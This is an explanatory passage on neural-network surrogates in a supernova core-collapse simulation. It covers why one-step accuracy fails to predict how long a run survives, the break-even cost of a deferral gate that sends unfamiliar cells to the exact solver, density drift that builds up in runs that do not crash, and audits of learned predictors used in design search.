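High accuracy on recorded data did not keep the simulation running. One network's predictions explained 98% of the variance in the electron fraction (the number of electrons per proton or neutron), yet the simulation crashed within two steps. The network also had to predict changes in energy that were usually far smaller than its error. Calculating the energy from other predicted quantities extended the run to 102 steps, but the collapse phase takes 53,203 steps.

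Thümmler and Kuroda then compared fourteen networks on the same held-out data. One-step error gave no useful ranking of how long the networks survived. The networks belonged to two families, and those trained on the two innermost cells had larger errors and survived longer than those trained on cells from the whole star. Across all fourteen networks, larger errors went with longer survival, with a rank correlation of +0.73. With family held constant, the correlation was −0.04, although fourteen networks are too few to exclude a moderate relationship in either direction.

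Survival time also varies so much that comparisons of single runs are unreliable. Networks for the inner cells trained with the same recipe but different random starts survived between 70 and 102 steps. In a later test, one set of weights ran for more than 2,000 steps in one implementation and crashed at step 293 in another, although the two implementations' outputs differed only by rounding error.

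### When deferral pays

To prevent crashes, Thümmler and Kuroda added a gate that sends a cell to the exact solver if its Mahalanobis distance from the training data is too large. Let the exact solver cost 1 unit per cell, the gate $g$ and the network $r$. If the gate defers a share $d$ of the cells, the average cost per cell is

$$g+d+(1-d)\,r .$$

Setting this equal to 1 gives the largest share that the gate can defer without a loss:

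$$d_{\text{break}}=\frac{1-g-r}{1-r}.$$

The network cost $r=0.17$. The table gives the break-even share for three versions of the gate.

| Gate | Cost $g$ | Break-even deferral |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 0.391 | 53% |
| With optimised compilation | 0.153 | 82% |
| Ignoring correlations between variables | 0.016 | 98% |

The gate kept the simulation running, but it deferred between 96.8% and 99.7% of the cells in the main tests. At 96.8% deferral, replacing the solver increased the computation for this part of the calculation by 36%, and the whole simulation ran at 0.94 to 0.96 times its original speed. With the better of two networks, 98.1% of cells were deferred, and even a gate that required no computation would have gained only 0.2% to 0.3%.

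Using a better network hardly reduced deferral. The gate deferred 98.1% of cells with a network whose median survival was 326 steps, and 99.7% with one whose median survival was 82 steps. When the network ran the simulation alone, its states were 73 times as far from the nearest recorded states as recorded states were from one another, so nearly all the simulated states were unfamiliar. A gate based on ensemble disagreement detected drifted states better but still deferred 94%.

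### A stable run with the wrong density

A run can be wrong even if it doesn't crash. In one gated run, the exact solver handled 99.88% of the cells and the network only 0.12%. Thümmler and Kuroda compared it with a run that used the exact solver throughout. For about 600 steps, the central density differed by less than 0.2%. The error then grew almost linearly, and by step 6,000 the density was 19.9% too low.

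With $L=1$, the recursion gives linear error growth for a constant bias. The exact solver does not remove this error, because it calculates the correct next state from whatever state it receives. The gate was also much better at detecting large errors than the small ones that accumulate. It ranked a bad step above an acceptable one with 99.6% probability for large errors, but only 66% when small errors counted as bad.

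The networks' errors had a consistent direction even for stars not in the training data. Neither training on several stars nor using a larger network removed this bias.

Pushforward training helped only partly. It made no measurable difference before the bounce. In an eight-step test on recorded data from after the bounce, the ordinary network's radiation error grew about fortyfold, while the pushforward-trained network's error stayed flat, although its one-step error was several times larger. The live simulation ran for 65 steps before failing, up from 31. The original instability in the dense core did not return, but the simulation failed in an outer cell unlike the two core cells used for training.

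The effect of DAgger, with the exact solver as the expert, also depended on the phase. Before the bounce, DAgger extended survival from 102 to 557 steps. After the bounce, it made all five networks worse and cut average survival from 64 to 6 steps.

### Which results are specific to this solver

The limit of 1.20 and the compute measurements are specific to this code on ordinary processors. All the live tests used one star of 9.6 solar masses, and the 19.9% density error comes from a single comparison before the bounce. The share of deferred cells also depends on the training data and the gate's threshold. Another simulation might stay close enough to its training data for most cells to use the network.

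The break-even formula applies wherever every case passes through the gate and then goes to one of two methods. Breaking even requires that the gate take little compute and that enough inputs remain familiar. Engineers can estimate both from a short trial before building the full system. They also need to compare the resulting trajectory with an exact one, since neither the formula nor a crash test measures the trajectory's accuracy.

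A learned predictor can save much more work when the exact method has to check only a few of its outputs. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies searches for good designs, such as neural network architectures. A predictor ranks many candidates, and the exact method evaluates only the top one. This reduced exact evaluations per verified design by a factor of 25 when the work of training and checking the predictor was spread over many designs, and by a factor of 14 in a campaign of 100 designs.

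The saving depends on an audit that repeats the actual selection by drawing a set of candidates, letting the predictor choose one, and evaluating that choice exactly. An audit of random candidates can miss errors that selection makes common, because the highest-ranked candidate is often one whose value the predictor overestimates. The audit result is valid only for the same predictor and candidate distribution, so engineers need new exact evaluations after retraining or drift. Ma and Zhao prove that if a search counts predictions as measurements, it can confirm a wrong choice with certainty, because the predictions are then checked only against the predictor's own output.
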